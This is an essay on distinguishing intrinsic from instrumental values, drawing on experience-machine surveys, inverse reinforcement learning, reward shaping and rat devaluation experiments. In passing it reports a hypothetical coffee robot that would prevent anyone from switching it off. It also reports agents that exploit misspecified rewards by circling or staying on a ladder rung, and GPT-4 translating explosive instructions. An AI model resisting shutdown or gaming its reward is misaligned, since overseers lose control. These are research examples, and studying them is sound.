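De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed Nozick's question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their lives in an experience machine, then asked whether they would want to leave. Twenty-four students answered each version of the question. The share who preferred to stay in the machine was 87% when their real life would be in a maximum security prison, and 50% when it would be that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

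Only half of people would leave the machine for a real life of luxury, which is surprising if people refuse Nozick's machine because they care so much about reality. De Brigard thinks people are reluctant to abandon the life they know, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference for keeping things as they are "status quo bias". In an example Weijers gives, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could swap it for the other at no cost, but only about 10% did.

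The students who turned down Monaco may not have been irrational, though. They may have been attached to the people they knew, or thought they knew, and valued those relationships for their own sake. Their answers also give hedonism little support. Most people would expect a millionaire artist's life to be more pleasant than their own, and someone who refuses to trade a familiar life for a more pleasant one seems to care about something besides pleasure.

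Weijers tried to make the choice more neutral by asking people to advise a stranger called Boris. Without knowing it, Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. About 55% of students said he should choose the machine, compared with 16% who chose it in Nozick's version. But Weijers had changed several things at once. An earlier run of his survey, in 2011, better isolates the effect of the starting point. In that run, 75 of 124 students chose the machine when Boris had divided his life equally, and 45 of 93 chose it when he hadn't. This difference of 12 percentage points could just about be chance. In a later summary, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes another 12 points to choosing for a stranger and 16 to removing other distractions from the story.

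Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed a different problem. People could think that living in reality is good for its own sake and still advise Boris to choose the machine, because they might think that being much happier there is worth more. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 people said Boris should choose the real one.

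A hedonist should say that the two lives are equally good, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy complains that Rowland's survey didn't allow that answer. The omission probably didn't matter much, because people who thought the lives equally good would presumably have split about evenly between them, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. But Boris loses no happiness by choosing reality in this version, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should tell him to choose it. Rowland's result suggests that most people give reality some weight, and Weijers's suggests that many would give it up for enough happiness.

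People may be giving some of that weight to contact with other people, not to reality itself. Weijers later asked 140 American adults about a machine that would give them far more enjoyable lives, and 42% said they should accept. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and would never be in touch with them again, whether or not they accepted. In that group, 68% said they should accept. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning in simulated experiences. But real people control the other characters these users meet, so the example doesn't show that they would be content without other people.

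How the experiences are delivered also matters. Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill that gives people pleasurable experiences, and found that 29% would accept the machine and 53% would accept the pill. The pill changes how people feel without cutting them off from the world, so someone who cares a great deal about reality could still accept it.

A person can use these comparisons to examine her own values. If she would refuse to enter the machine but would also refuse to leave if she were already inside, her refusal to enter is weak evidence that she values reality. If she would enter once her friends had gone, she was staying out mainly for them. Changing one detail at a time narrows down what she should ask about, though it won't settle whether she values her friends for their own sake.

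### Is the wish for reality only a learned means?

Hedonists can accept that people want real friends and argue that people learned to want them because of pleasure. Matthew Silverstein defended a view of this kind in 2000, arguing that pleasure determines how all our desires form. A child might come to want real friends because they have been more fun than imaginary ones. As an adult she would go on wanting them even when a machine could give her more pleasure, so her refusal to plug in would not be evidence that anything other than pleasure is good.

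The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein has to assume that people are ultimately motivated only by pleasure, and that those who refuse the machine seem to be counterexamples. He can reply that they are unconsciously seeking pleasure, but nobody has shown this. It is more plausible that some people refuse partly because the thought of plugging in distresses them. People put off going to the dentist for a similar reason.

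Even if Silverstein is right about where the desire came from, its origin doesn't determine what it is for now, as with the collector of Princess Diana's dress. Suppose a woman fully believes that the machine would make her happier but refuses because her husband wouldn't be in it. She may have come to want his company because it gave her pleasure, but it would be strange to say that she now wants it only for the pleasure.

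Silverstein's argument is stronger on whether real company is in fact worth having for its own sake. If pleasure would have led her to want it whether or not it was, the strength of her desire is not good evidence that it is.

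## Do an agent's choices show which of its values are intrinsic?

Suppose two agents, A and B, can each do a day's work for money and spend the money on food. A values food at 10 and getting money at 0. B values food at 6 and getting money at 4. Each values a day's work at −1. As long as money buys food, A gains 10 − 1 = 9 by working and B gains 4 + 6 − 1 = 9. Both go to work, and nobody watching them could tell them apart. Then the shops close for good and money buys nothing. A would now lose 1 by working, so A stops. B still gains 4 − 1 = 3 and keeps working.

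B values money for its own sake and A doesn't. Their choices showed this only after the world changed, but neither agent had to imagine anything, so the evidence doesn't depend on how well they can imagine something without its consequences. It shows only whether an agent values money for its own sake, not whether money is worth valuing that way.

Machine-learning researchers study this kind of inference, which they call inverse reinforcement learning, to work out people's goals from their behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell gave two reasons in 2000 for studying it: it might help to model how people and animals learn, and it could supply goals for a machine that has to behave well in a particular setting.

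The field distinguishes reward from expected future reward. Reward is what a situation is worth at the moment it occurs, apart from what follows. Expected future reward is what the situation is worth once you count everything likely to follow:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

Here r₀ is the reward in situation s itself, r₁ is the reward one step later, and E means the average over what might happen. The discount rate γ, which is at most 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent has to wait. The technical literature calls V "value". A reward in these models is a number that an observer infers from choices, not a feeling. With γ = 1, getting money has an expected future reward of 10 for both A and B, though its own reward is 0 for A and 4 for B. A sensible agent chooses by expected future reward, so its choices show what money is worth to it in total, but not how much of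 that total comes from the money itself.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe a general pattern that explains why A and B make the same choices. If one situation always leads to a second, and nothing else leads to the second, you can add to the reward for the first and subtract the same amount, adjusted for the delay, from the reward for the second without changing which choices are best. B's values are A's with 4 moved from food to money. Free food would break this pattern, as closed shops do. Given a choice between a free meal and a concert worth 8 to each of them, A would take the meal and B would go to the concert.

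### Reward shaping

Engineers faced the same problem in reverse when they wanted to reward an agent for useful steps without changing its eventual behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for riding in the right direction. It rode in circles around its starting point because they hadn't penalised it for riding away from the goal. Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) gives a simpler example in which each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move towards the goal adds 3. A move forward then gains 2 and a move back loses 1, so the agent can collect reward indefinitely by going back and forth without reaching the goal.

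Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and whenever the agent goes from s to s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Whatever behaviour was best before is still best, in every environment. In Klassen's example, the rider would gain 3 for a move forward but lose 3 for a move back, so going back and forth would no longer pay.

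Over a whole journey, the agent gains each situation's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Once you allow for discounting, these gains and losses cancel exactly, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the situation it started in. The agent can't change where it started, so the bonuses give it no reason to prefer one journey to another. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, any other change to the rewards can lead the agent to behave worse, unless you assume something about its environment.

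An agent can therefore get a reward for a means and still behave exactly like one that doesn't. Let C value food at 10, as A does. C also gains 4 whenever it gets money and loses 4 whenever it parts with money, and dying with money counts as parting with it. When money buys food, C gains 4 − 1 − 4 + 10 = 9 by working. When money buys nothing, working gives C 4 − 1 − 4 = −1, so it stays at home, just like A. A and C will behave the same way in every environment. B behaved differently from A because it never had to give back its 4.

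A change in C itself might show which of its values are intrinsic. Its gain and loss cancel only at a particular degree of patience. If C became much less patient, it would care less about losing 4 in the distant future than about gaining 4 today, and it might start working for useless money.

It is debatable whether C values money for its own sake. If valuing something is only a matter of what you would choose, A and C have the same values, written down in two ways. But many people are pleased on payday and sorry to hand over the cash. If C is like that, it differs from A in a way that its choices can't show.

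### What a change of environment can show

C escapes detection because its rewards depend on the result of each action. Suppose instead that reward can depend only on the situation and the action. An agent could still copy A in a world where employers always pay, by getting an extra 4 for working and 4 less for spending the money. These changes cancel out only if the employer always pays. If the employer pays on only one day in twenty, A expects 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 from a day's work and quits. The copy still gets its extra 4 every day it works, so it expects 4 − 1 + 0.05 × 6 = 3.3 and keeps working.

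Cao and colleagues proved a version of this idea for an agent that sometimes picks a worse option, but does so less often the more it would lose. The probability that it takes action a in situation s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q(s, a) is the expected future reward of taking that action and λ measures how erratic the agent is. An observer can therefore use how often the agent makes mistakes to infer how strongly it prefers one option to another. An agent that always picks a best option reveals much less. For example, its choices are always consistent with it caring about nothing, since every action would then be equally good.

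Even the erratic agent doesn't reveal its rewards in a single environment. Let π(a|s) be how often it takes action a in situation s, and let T(s′|s, a) be the probability that the action leads to s′. An observer can make up any expected future reward v(s) for each situation, and the rewards

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

will produce exactly the behaviour he has seen. Counting shows why. With ten situations and three actions in each, there are thirty unknown rewards. But the three frequencies in each situation have to add up to 1, so he has only twenty independent observations, and ten numbers remain free.

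An observer can determine these ten numbers by also watching the agent in a second environment. He has to know the transition probabilities, the discount rate and λ in both environments, and the agent's rewards must be the same in both. The agent's choices in the first environment stay the same if its rewards change by w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′), for any function w. Its choices in the second stay the same under a change of the same form, with that environment's γ and T and any function w̃. The two environments must be such that these changes can be equal only when w or w̃ is constant, which means adding the same amount to every reward. Cao and colleagues call such a pair "value-distinguishing". The agent's choices in the two environments then determine all its rewards up to that constant, which never affects a choice.

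Observing A and B in a new place won't always reveal how their values differ. If they moved to another town where the shops were open, they would look as similar as before. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore studies which environments to observe an expert in, since each demonstration is expensive.

When reward depends only on the situation, not the action, an agent's choices in a single environment are sometimes enough to identify it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives strict conditions under which one method succeeds, including that each action's result is certain. A and B fail a condition of this kind, because in their world money always leads to food and nothing else does. The paper also shows that the shaping problem returns when reward can also depend on the action.

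All these results require an assumption about what rewards can depend on. If rewards can depend on where an action leads, as C's do, an observer may learn almost nothing from one environment about the rewards in another. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that the rewards he infers can then be practically anything wherever actions have different effects in the new environment. Observing the agent in more environments would narrow the possibilities but would never rule out potential-based shaping. An observer who concludes that he is watching A rather than C must therefore be relying on an assumption about the agent's rewards.

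### Taking means for ends

A machine that misjudges which of a person's values are intrinsic may help them in the wrong way. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

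A common method of learning what people want would get the second case wrong. People choose between two short clips of behaviour, and a program finds the rewards that best explain their choices, assuming that people add up the rewards within each clip. But people also think about what would happen after the clip ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, the program learns expected future reward instead of reward, up to a constant, when each clip shows a single step, both clips in a pair start from the same situation, and the comparisons link all the situations together. The two clips then differ only in the situation where they end. The person's preference reflects everything she expects from there on, but the program treats all of it as the reward for that situation itself. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and expected future reward.

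They use an example with three states to show how badly this can turn out. The agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and otherwise stays there. Success takes it to the means, where the reward is −1. It can stay at the means for any number of steps or move on to the end, where the reward is M. After the end, it always returns to the common state. These transitions give the long-run frequencies in Marklund and colleagues' proof, where each step at the means is matched by one step at the end and an average of 1/ε steps in the common state.

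Let M = 20 and ε = 1/100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and yields 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a step, which is the best the agent can do. Suppose the agent instead maximises a proxy that is correct except that it assigns 1 to the means instead of −1. Under the proxy, a full round yields 21, or about 0.21 a step, while staying at the means yields 1 a step. So the agent goes to the means and never leaves. Its true reward is then −1 a step, the worst possible result.

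A proxy reward of 0.2 for the means would have been enough to trap the agent there. The standard method could easily produce a far larger error. In this example, expected future reward is about 18.6 higher for the means than for the common state, and about 19.8 higher for the end. A program that learned these numbers in place of rewards would reward the means nearly as much as the end. Even a mixture of 93% true reward and 7% expected future reward would keep the agent at the means forever.

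The theorem covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the best outcomes are hard to repeat but an unrewarding step towards them is easy to repeat. They point to the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. A program that Ibarz and colleagues trained on learned rewards climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

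### Separating goals from beliefs

If the trouble is that people think ahead, the obvious remedy is to let the model do so too. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume that a person scores each clip by

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T),

the rewards along the way plus whatever she expects to follow from the place where the clip ends. The program then estimates r and V together. It can separate them because rewards count at every step, while her expectations count only at the last. If two clips end in the same place, V cancels, and only what happened on the way can explain her preference. Alice's assistant could ask her to choose between two dinners that would leave her equally healthy.

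Her expectations don't have to be correct. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One believed walls stopped the robot. The other believed it could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she thought the other corners were close to the goal. The two people often chose differently, but the program recovered the same goal from both. When the clips in each pair ended in different places, the program needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the full range of rewards. It learned faster when the clips ended in the same place.

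They prove that this works in general from two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between whole futures. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following from the first to the one she imagines following from the second, and that she imagines these futures in one consistent way. If both axioms hold, some pair of functions r and V fits her choices, and in any pair that fits, r expresses her preferences between whole futures.

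The second axiom is quite demanding. It also requires that, in the future the agent imagines, her starting situation has no lasting effect on how often she ends up in each situation. Someone who thinks that choosing a career will change the rest of her life may not meet this requirement. The axiom also requires the agent to judge the events in each clip as described, without letting her beliefs about them change the description.

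Comparisons between clips can reveal more about a person's rewards than ordinary choices can. Skalse and colleagues consider people who add up the rewards within each clip and make mistakes in the same regular way as Cao and colleagues' agent. Given unlimited comparisons between clips that may start anywhere, an observer can recover the reward for every possible transition. This would even distinguish A from C. Suppose the observer asks each of them to compare two clips, one that starts with money in hand and ends with a meal, and one that starts empty-handed and ends with a concert worth 8. A prefers the meal, at 10. C prefers the concert, because it loses 4 when it pays and gets only 6 from the meal. The observer has to ask because nobody faces such a choice in life, where every option starts from the person's current situation.

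### Supplying the end for free

Closing the shops makes money useless, which tests whether A and B want it only for food. You could also test this by giving them food. If they had plenty to eat whether or not they worked, A would stop working, while B would still gain 4 − 1 = 3 from working.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to define intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if another action would be just as good for it, were that other action guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Someone who waters her plants intends them to grow, since she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. A man who sets fire to his garage for the insurance money may also destroy a neighbour's car. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway, so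 he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

In a causal account of instrumental goals, Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to something that contributes to its utility. For a robot that fetches coffee, such outcomes include getting the beans, running the espresso machine and preventing anyone from switching the robot off. If any of these were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip that step.

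The definition counts both the beans and the coffee as intended, so it doesn't by itself distinguish means from ends. To separate them, you have to guarantee the later outcome and see whether the agent still pursues the earlier one. A robot that keeps collecting beans when its coffee is certain to arrive must want the beans for something else, or for their own sake.

Sometimes you have to guarantee several outcomes together. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough. They therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make keeping her money just as good. The same approach helps with the woman who walks to keep fit and to think, when either would be reason enough. If she could do both equally well at home and still went out, something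 else about walking must matter to her.

Ward and colleagues also turned their definition into a behavioural test, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent acts differently. They applied it to programs other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game where the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, the program still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't its whole reason for going there. Another program, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was. Both programs would have seemed to want the coin in ordinary levels.

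The test agrees with the definition only if the agent always adapts in the best possible way and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. The test can also mislead when guaranteeing an outcome changes something else. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the extra sentence may have alerted it to what the instructions were for, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

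### Using your own past choices

Suppose the nurse wants to know whether she values nursing for its own sake or only for the pay. She can learn very little from twenty years of turning up for work if the hospital paid her every month. She is like someone watching A and B before the shops close. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that choices in a fixed environment are compatible with different rewards in cases that never occur, as well as with rewards that differ by potential-based shaping. If she has never been able to afford to work for nothing, she can't learn from her record whether she would if she could.

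She should look for exceptions, such as a time when she helped at a clinic that couldn't pay her, or when she inherited enough to live on for a year and went to work anyway. She would still have to ask what else kept her working, such as her friends on the ward or the fear of losing her job.

She has an advantage over an outside observer because she may remember what she expected when she made the choice. It doesn't matter much whether her expectations were correct. If she took a post because she mistakenly thought it would lead to a teaching job, her choice is evidence that she wanted to teach, not that she wanted the post for its own sake. But people can misremember their reasons, and she may now prefer to think that she didn't take the post for the money.

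The theorem about two environments also assumes that the agent's rewards are the same in both. If the nurse needed the money at 25 but still nurses at 50, when she doesn't need it, she may have valued nursing for its own sake all along, or she may have come to love it in between. The comparison is better evidence of what she values now than of what she valued at 25. She also has far fewer choices to learn from than the 15,000 in Marklund and Van Roy's simulation. And as Skalse and colleagues warn, people rarely make mistakes in the regular way these models assume.

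People can also easily read their own record the way the standard method would read Alice's. Greenberg's man who went into finance to gain autonomy could look back after ten years, see that he had chosen money every time, and conclude that money was what he valued. Acting on that conclusion, he would keep choosing money, and his record would seem to support it even more strongly. He would be like the agent that stays at the means, because earning another year's salary is easier than starting a freer life.

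But people can also change their circumstances on purpose. The nurse could take three months' unpaid leave and see whether she volunteers at a clinic. This is a better test than moving to another hospital, where she would keep working whether she nursed for the pay or because she loved it.

Even then, she might volunteer only because she has gone to work every morning for twenty years and doesn't know what else to do. The models in this section treat choices as attempts to get something, so they would misclassify her habit as love of the job. Psychologists face the same difficulty when a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

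## What have animal experiments shown about telling ends from means?

When a rat presses a lever for food, it probably doesn't care about the lever itself. Psychologists can check this with a devaluation test, in which they make a result worthless to the animal and see whether it still seeks what used to lead to that result. If the rat was pressing only to get food, it should stop once it no longer wants any. Closing the shops to agents A and B broke the link between money and food, whereas the devaluation test leaves the link alone and makes the food worthless.

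The usual way to put a rat off a food is to make it ill after eating it. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* describes doing this with rats that had pressed levers for two foods, pellets and a vanilla-flavoured sugar solution. Each rat had 15 minutes with one of the foods, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. On another day it had the other food, followed by a harmless injection of salt water. The researchers went through this cycle five times. They used two foods because illness could make a rat sluggish, and a sluggish rat would press less for both. If a rat presses less only for the food that was followed by illness, it was pressing for that food in particular.

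The lever must produce nothing during the test. Otherwise the rat could press, taste the food, find it disgusting and stop, which wouldn't tell us why it had been pressing before. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) traces the first successful test to Adams and Dickinson in 1981. With the lever producing nothing, Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less once illness had put them off the food they used to earn.

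In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press one lever when they got one signal and a different lever when they got another. Illness then put some of them off the sugar pellets they had been earning. When pressing produced no pellets, these rats pressed as much as rats that still liked the pellets. When the levers produced pellets again, the rats that had been put off them pressed less. They probably did not value pressing for its own sake, since they could have kept pressing and left the pellets uneaten. More likely, the signals had come to trigger the presses directly, as a habit.

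A rat that stops pressing was therefore pressing to get the food, but a rat that carries on may be pressing only out of habit. The psychologist Francesco Rigoli writes in *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) that rats usually carry on after long training and stop after short training.

### A cue that outlasts its reward

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) reported an experiment with rats in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*. As Rigoli describes it, the rats first saw a visual cue, such as a light, followed by sugar water. The researchers then put the rats off sugar water by making them ill. After that, they gave the rats a lever for the first time. It produced the cue but no sugar water, and the rats pressed it repeatedly. An old habit can't explain this, because the rats had never earned sugar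 water with the lever.

A conditioned reinforcer is a once neutral signal that an animal will work for after it has been paired with a reward. Psychologists had known about conditioned reinforcers for decades, but a rat might work for a light simply because it expects food to follow. Parkinson and colleagues found that rats worked for a cue even when they no longer wanted the reward it had led to.

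Burke, Franz and colleagues repeated the result with flavoured sugar pellets in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (2007). They played or showed rats a cue for 30 seconds and delivered three pellets. They then made half the rats ill after eating the pellets, until those rats refused them. The other half became ill on different days, so they were just as ill but still liked the pellets. For the test, the researchers removed the food cup and gave each rat two actions, such as pressing a lever and pulling a chain. One action turned on the pellet cue for one second, and the other turned on a control cue for the same time. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the pellet cue (p = 0.043), and the rats that no longer liked the pellets worked about as much for it as those that still did.

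The paper gives a total of 11 rats, though its statistics imply a few more, and an experiment that small could easily miss a moderate drop. But Burke and colleagues found the same pattern in another set of rats, the comparison group in a study of brain damage.

They also created a cue that worked as a means. Rats first learned that a light predicted, for example, grape pellets. The researchers then presented the light together with a new sound and delivered banana pellets, which the rats liked equally well. Because the light already led the rats to expect something good, they could learn only the flavour from the sound. Five rats trained this way worked as hard for the sound as for an ordinary cue. In a related experiment from the same laboratory, rats stopped working for this kind of sound altogether once they no longer liked the flavour.

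An ordinary cue can therefore appeal to a rat in two ways. It calls a particular food to mind, and that appeal disappears when the food is spoiled. It also seems to produce a good feeling that doesn't depend on any particular food. Burke and colleagues think this feeling explains why rats still work for a cue when they no longer want the food it used to bring. If so, even those rats may value the cue only as a means to the feeling, like the woman who values crosswords only for the fun.

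### Signals of signals

Rigoli describes an experiment by the psychologist Robert Rescorla in which animals first learned that a light came before food. They then learned that a tone came before the light, with no food involved. Finally, Rescorla made the food unattractive, for example by letting the animals eat their fill. They stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone.

If the animals had cared about the tone only because it led to the light, and about the light only because it led to food, spoiling the food should have affected both. Fear works similarly. After rats learned that a light meant a shock and a tone meant the light, researchers removed their fear of the light by showing it many times without a shock, but the rats still feared the tone.

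Rigoli concludes that the light was partly a means and partly an end, while the tone was wholly an end. But it would be strange for animals to value the tone for its own sake more fully than the light that had made them care about it. The tone had never come before food, so perhaps going off the food did nothing to remind the animals that the tone was no longer useful. Rescorla also measured reactions like salivation rather than how hard the animals would work for the tone. Rigoli notes that nobody has yet tested whether animals that have gone off the food would press a lever for a tone like this.

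### Has the means become an end?

Rigoli's theory starts from a model like Yudkowsky's, with a list of what each outcome is worth in itself. He calls an outcome an end if its value on that list isn't zero. Some of these values are innate, such as those of food and pain. He argues that others are learned. An animal first learns to value a light because food follows it, and the light's value then goes onto the list, where it no longer depends on food.

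A standard equation for the first step is

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t)).

V is the value the animal attaches to the light, R is the value of what follows the light on that occasion, and α is how fast the animal learns. Suppose the food is worth 10 and α is 0.5. Starting from 0, V rises to 5 after one pairing, then to 7.5, 8.75 and about 9.4. If the food then makes the animal ill in a place without the light, the food may have negative value to the animal, but V is still about 9.4 because it changes only when the light appears. Researchers call a stored number like this a cached value.

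The equation also suggests a simpler explanation of Parkinson and colleagues' result. V began as an estimate of the value of what follows the light, and the rats may not have corrected it yet. Suppose a boy loves the chime of an ice-cream van, then gets violently ill from the same ice cream at a party and can't stand it afterwards. He may still feel a moment of excitement the next time he hears the chime. We wouldn't conclude that he values chimes for their own sake, because the excitement is left over from when he liked the ice cream.

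Rigoli considers the objection that a cached value can't, by definition, be part of what an agent values for its own sake. He replies that this is too strict, because anyone who thinks ends can be learned has to allow that learned values might become ends. This is a fair answer to an objection based on definitions, but it shows only that the light could have become an end. The rats would have pressed the lever whether or not it had.

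He also suggests why evolution might have turned means into ends. Planning every step back from food or safety would take too much thought, just as a chess player can't work through every possible game. An animal can save effort by pursuing something that usually leads to food without checking each time whether it still does. This is plausible, but it would explain equally well why an animal might pursue something only as a means and rarely re-examine it.

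The two explanations predict different behavior once the animal has often seen the light with nothing after it. By the equation, an estimate of 9.4 would fall to 4.7, then 2.3, then 1.2, and the rat would soon stop working for the light. If the rat valued the light for its own sake, it would have no reason to lose interest when nothing followed. Rigoli reports that animals do gradually stop working for conditioned reinforcers that no longer come with a reward, which is evidence against his view, at least for most such cues.

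This evidence isn't conclusive. An animal that has stopped reacting to a signal in one cage often reacts to it again in a different cage or after some time, so its original learning seems to survive. Rigoli thinks learned ends might persist in the same way, but researchers don't yet know whether they do. Even if they do, a rat that starts pressing again in a new cage may just think that food is more likely there.

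A better experiment would put rats off the food and then present the light alone, in several places over several weeks, until they no longer behaved as if they expected anything to follow. The rats would then get a lever that turned on the light. If they pressed it as steadily as hungry rats work for food, it would be hard to argue that they were relying on an old estimate. If they ignored the lever, they might never have valued the light for its own sake, or they might have valued it for a while and then lost interest. The experiment could therefore give good evidence that a means had become an end, but only weaker evidence that it hadn't.

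### Ends learned from other people

Rigoli thinks people can also acquire ends by watching what others pursue. His best evidence comes from an experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek with children aged three to five. At first, getting a small plastic disc for each correct answer did not improve the children's performance. After they watched other children receive discs, they did better on a task when correct answers earned them a disc.

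Nobody had ever given these children anything in exchange for a disc, so Rigoli concludes that the discs had become ends. But a child who sees other children collecting discs could easily think they are good for something, or might want one to avoid being left out. Researchers could use the devaluation test here too, by showing the children that discs can't be exchanged for anything, letting them see that their friends had lost interest, and checking whether they still tried to earn discs.

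Other studies are harder to interpret. In one, people chose between two symbols that each had some chance of paying out money, and they were more likely to choose a symbol after watching somebody else choose it. They may have come to like the symbol, or they may have assumed the other person knew it paid well. In another, reading about a person trying to earn money made readers try harder to earn it themselves, but only if they already cared about money. The reading seems to have reminded them of a goal they already had, so if anything the result counts against the idea that people pick up new ends this way.

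### Rats that have to taste the food

An animal's sense of how much it wants a food can also be out of date. In 1992 Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let some of them eat until they were full. When he tested them without giving any food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When the lever produced food again, the full rats stopped after a few presses. Rigoli explains that they had only ever eaten this food while hungry, and had to eat it while full to discover that they no longer wanted it. Learning a food's value in this way is called incentive learning.

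The same thing happens when animals get hungrier. Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018), in *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, trained mice to press a lever for sugar water after only two hours without food. They then kept some mice from eating for 16 hours and gave both groups free sugar water, which the hungrier mice licked up more eagerly. The next day they tested all the mice for five minutes without sugar water. The hungrier mice pressed faster than they had in training and the others didn't, though the difference between the two groups was only borderline significant.

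The researchers then checked whether hunger alone was enough. They made a new set of mice equally hungry but let only some taste sugar water in that state. The mice that had tasted it pressed the lever more in the test than those that hadn't. It made little difference whether they had tasted it in the training box or somewhere else, so they needed the taste rather than a reminder of the lever.

Mice that went from very hungry to barely hungry pressed less after tasting sugar water in their new state. Baltz and colleagues didn't include mice that became less hungry without tasting anything, so the evidence that tasting is necessary when hunger falls comes from Balleine's rats.

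Very young animals may even have to learn to look for food when they are hungry. In *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, Burton and Balleine (2022) describe an experiment in which hungry rat pups searched for food only if they had eaten while hungry before. Likewise, thirsty pups searched for water only if they had drunk while thirsty before. Food is as likely as anything to be an end for a rat, but the pups seem to have learned from experience when to pursue it.

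Someone who thinks reality gives no feedback on ends could argue that the rats' real end was the pleasure of eating, or relief from hunger. Balleine's rats would then have learned only that food gives little pleasure on a full stomach, which is an ordinary discovery about a means. The experiments can't rule that out, but they create a practical problem for the devaluation test, because an animal may keep seeking a thing only because it hasn't yet experienced how little it now wants the result. Rats that refuse a food after getting ill from it have had that experience, but rats that have just eaten their fill of something else may not have.

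### The salt cue

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that rats don't always need to taste something again before they start to want it. They trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the wall. When the first lever appeared, the rat got a squirt of sugar water through a tube in its mouth. When the second appeared, it got a solution about three times as salty as seawater, which rats find disgusting. The third lever was followed by nothing. The rats didn't have to press anything, but they quickly learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

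After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that made their bodies react as if they were badly short of salt. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so they had never been in this state. The next day the levers slid out again, without the solutions. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as they always had and ignored the third one.

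The rats had never tasted that solution as anything but disgusting, so a stored record of past enjoyment can't explain what they did. By the equation for V, the salt lever should have had a negative value until the rats tasted the salt again and liked it. Robinson and Berridge think that a rat remembers what the lever signals, in this case an intensely salty taste, and that its brain works out afresh what that taste is worth in its present condition. In the model they use, the learned value r becomes

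r + log κ,

to which the model adds the discounted value of whatever comes later. Here κ is 1 in the condition in which the rat learned, so that log κ is 0 and nothing changes. It grows when the body needs salt. If r is −2, the sum becomes positive once κ exceeds about 7.4, taking natural logarithms. This describes the result neatly, but it doesn't predict it, since nothing in the formula says how large κ should be. And κ has to be specific to salt, because the rats showed no more interest in the sugar lever than before.

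When the rats finally got the salty solution again, they licked their lips and paws, as rats do for sugar. A few days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the lever attracted them much less. Their last experience of the solution had been pleasant, so again they were not just repeating what they had learned from it.

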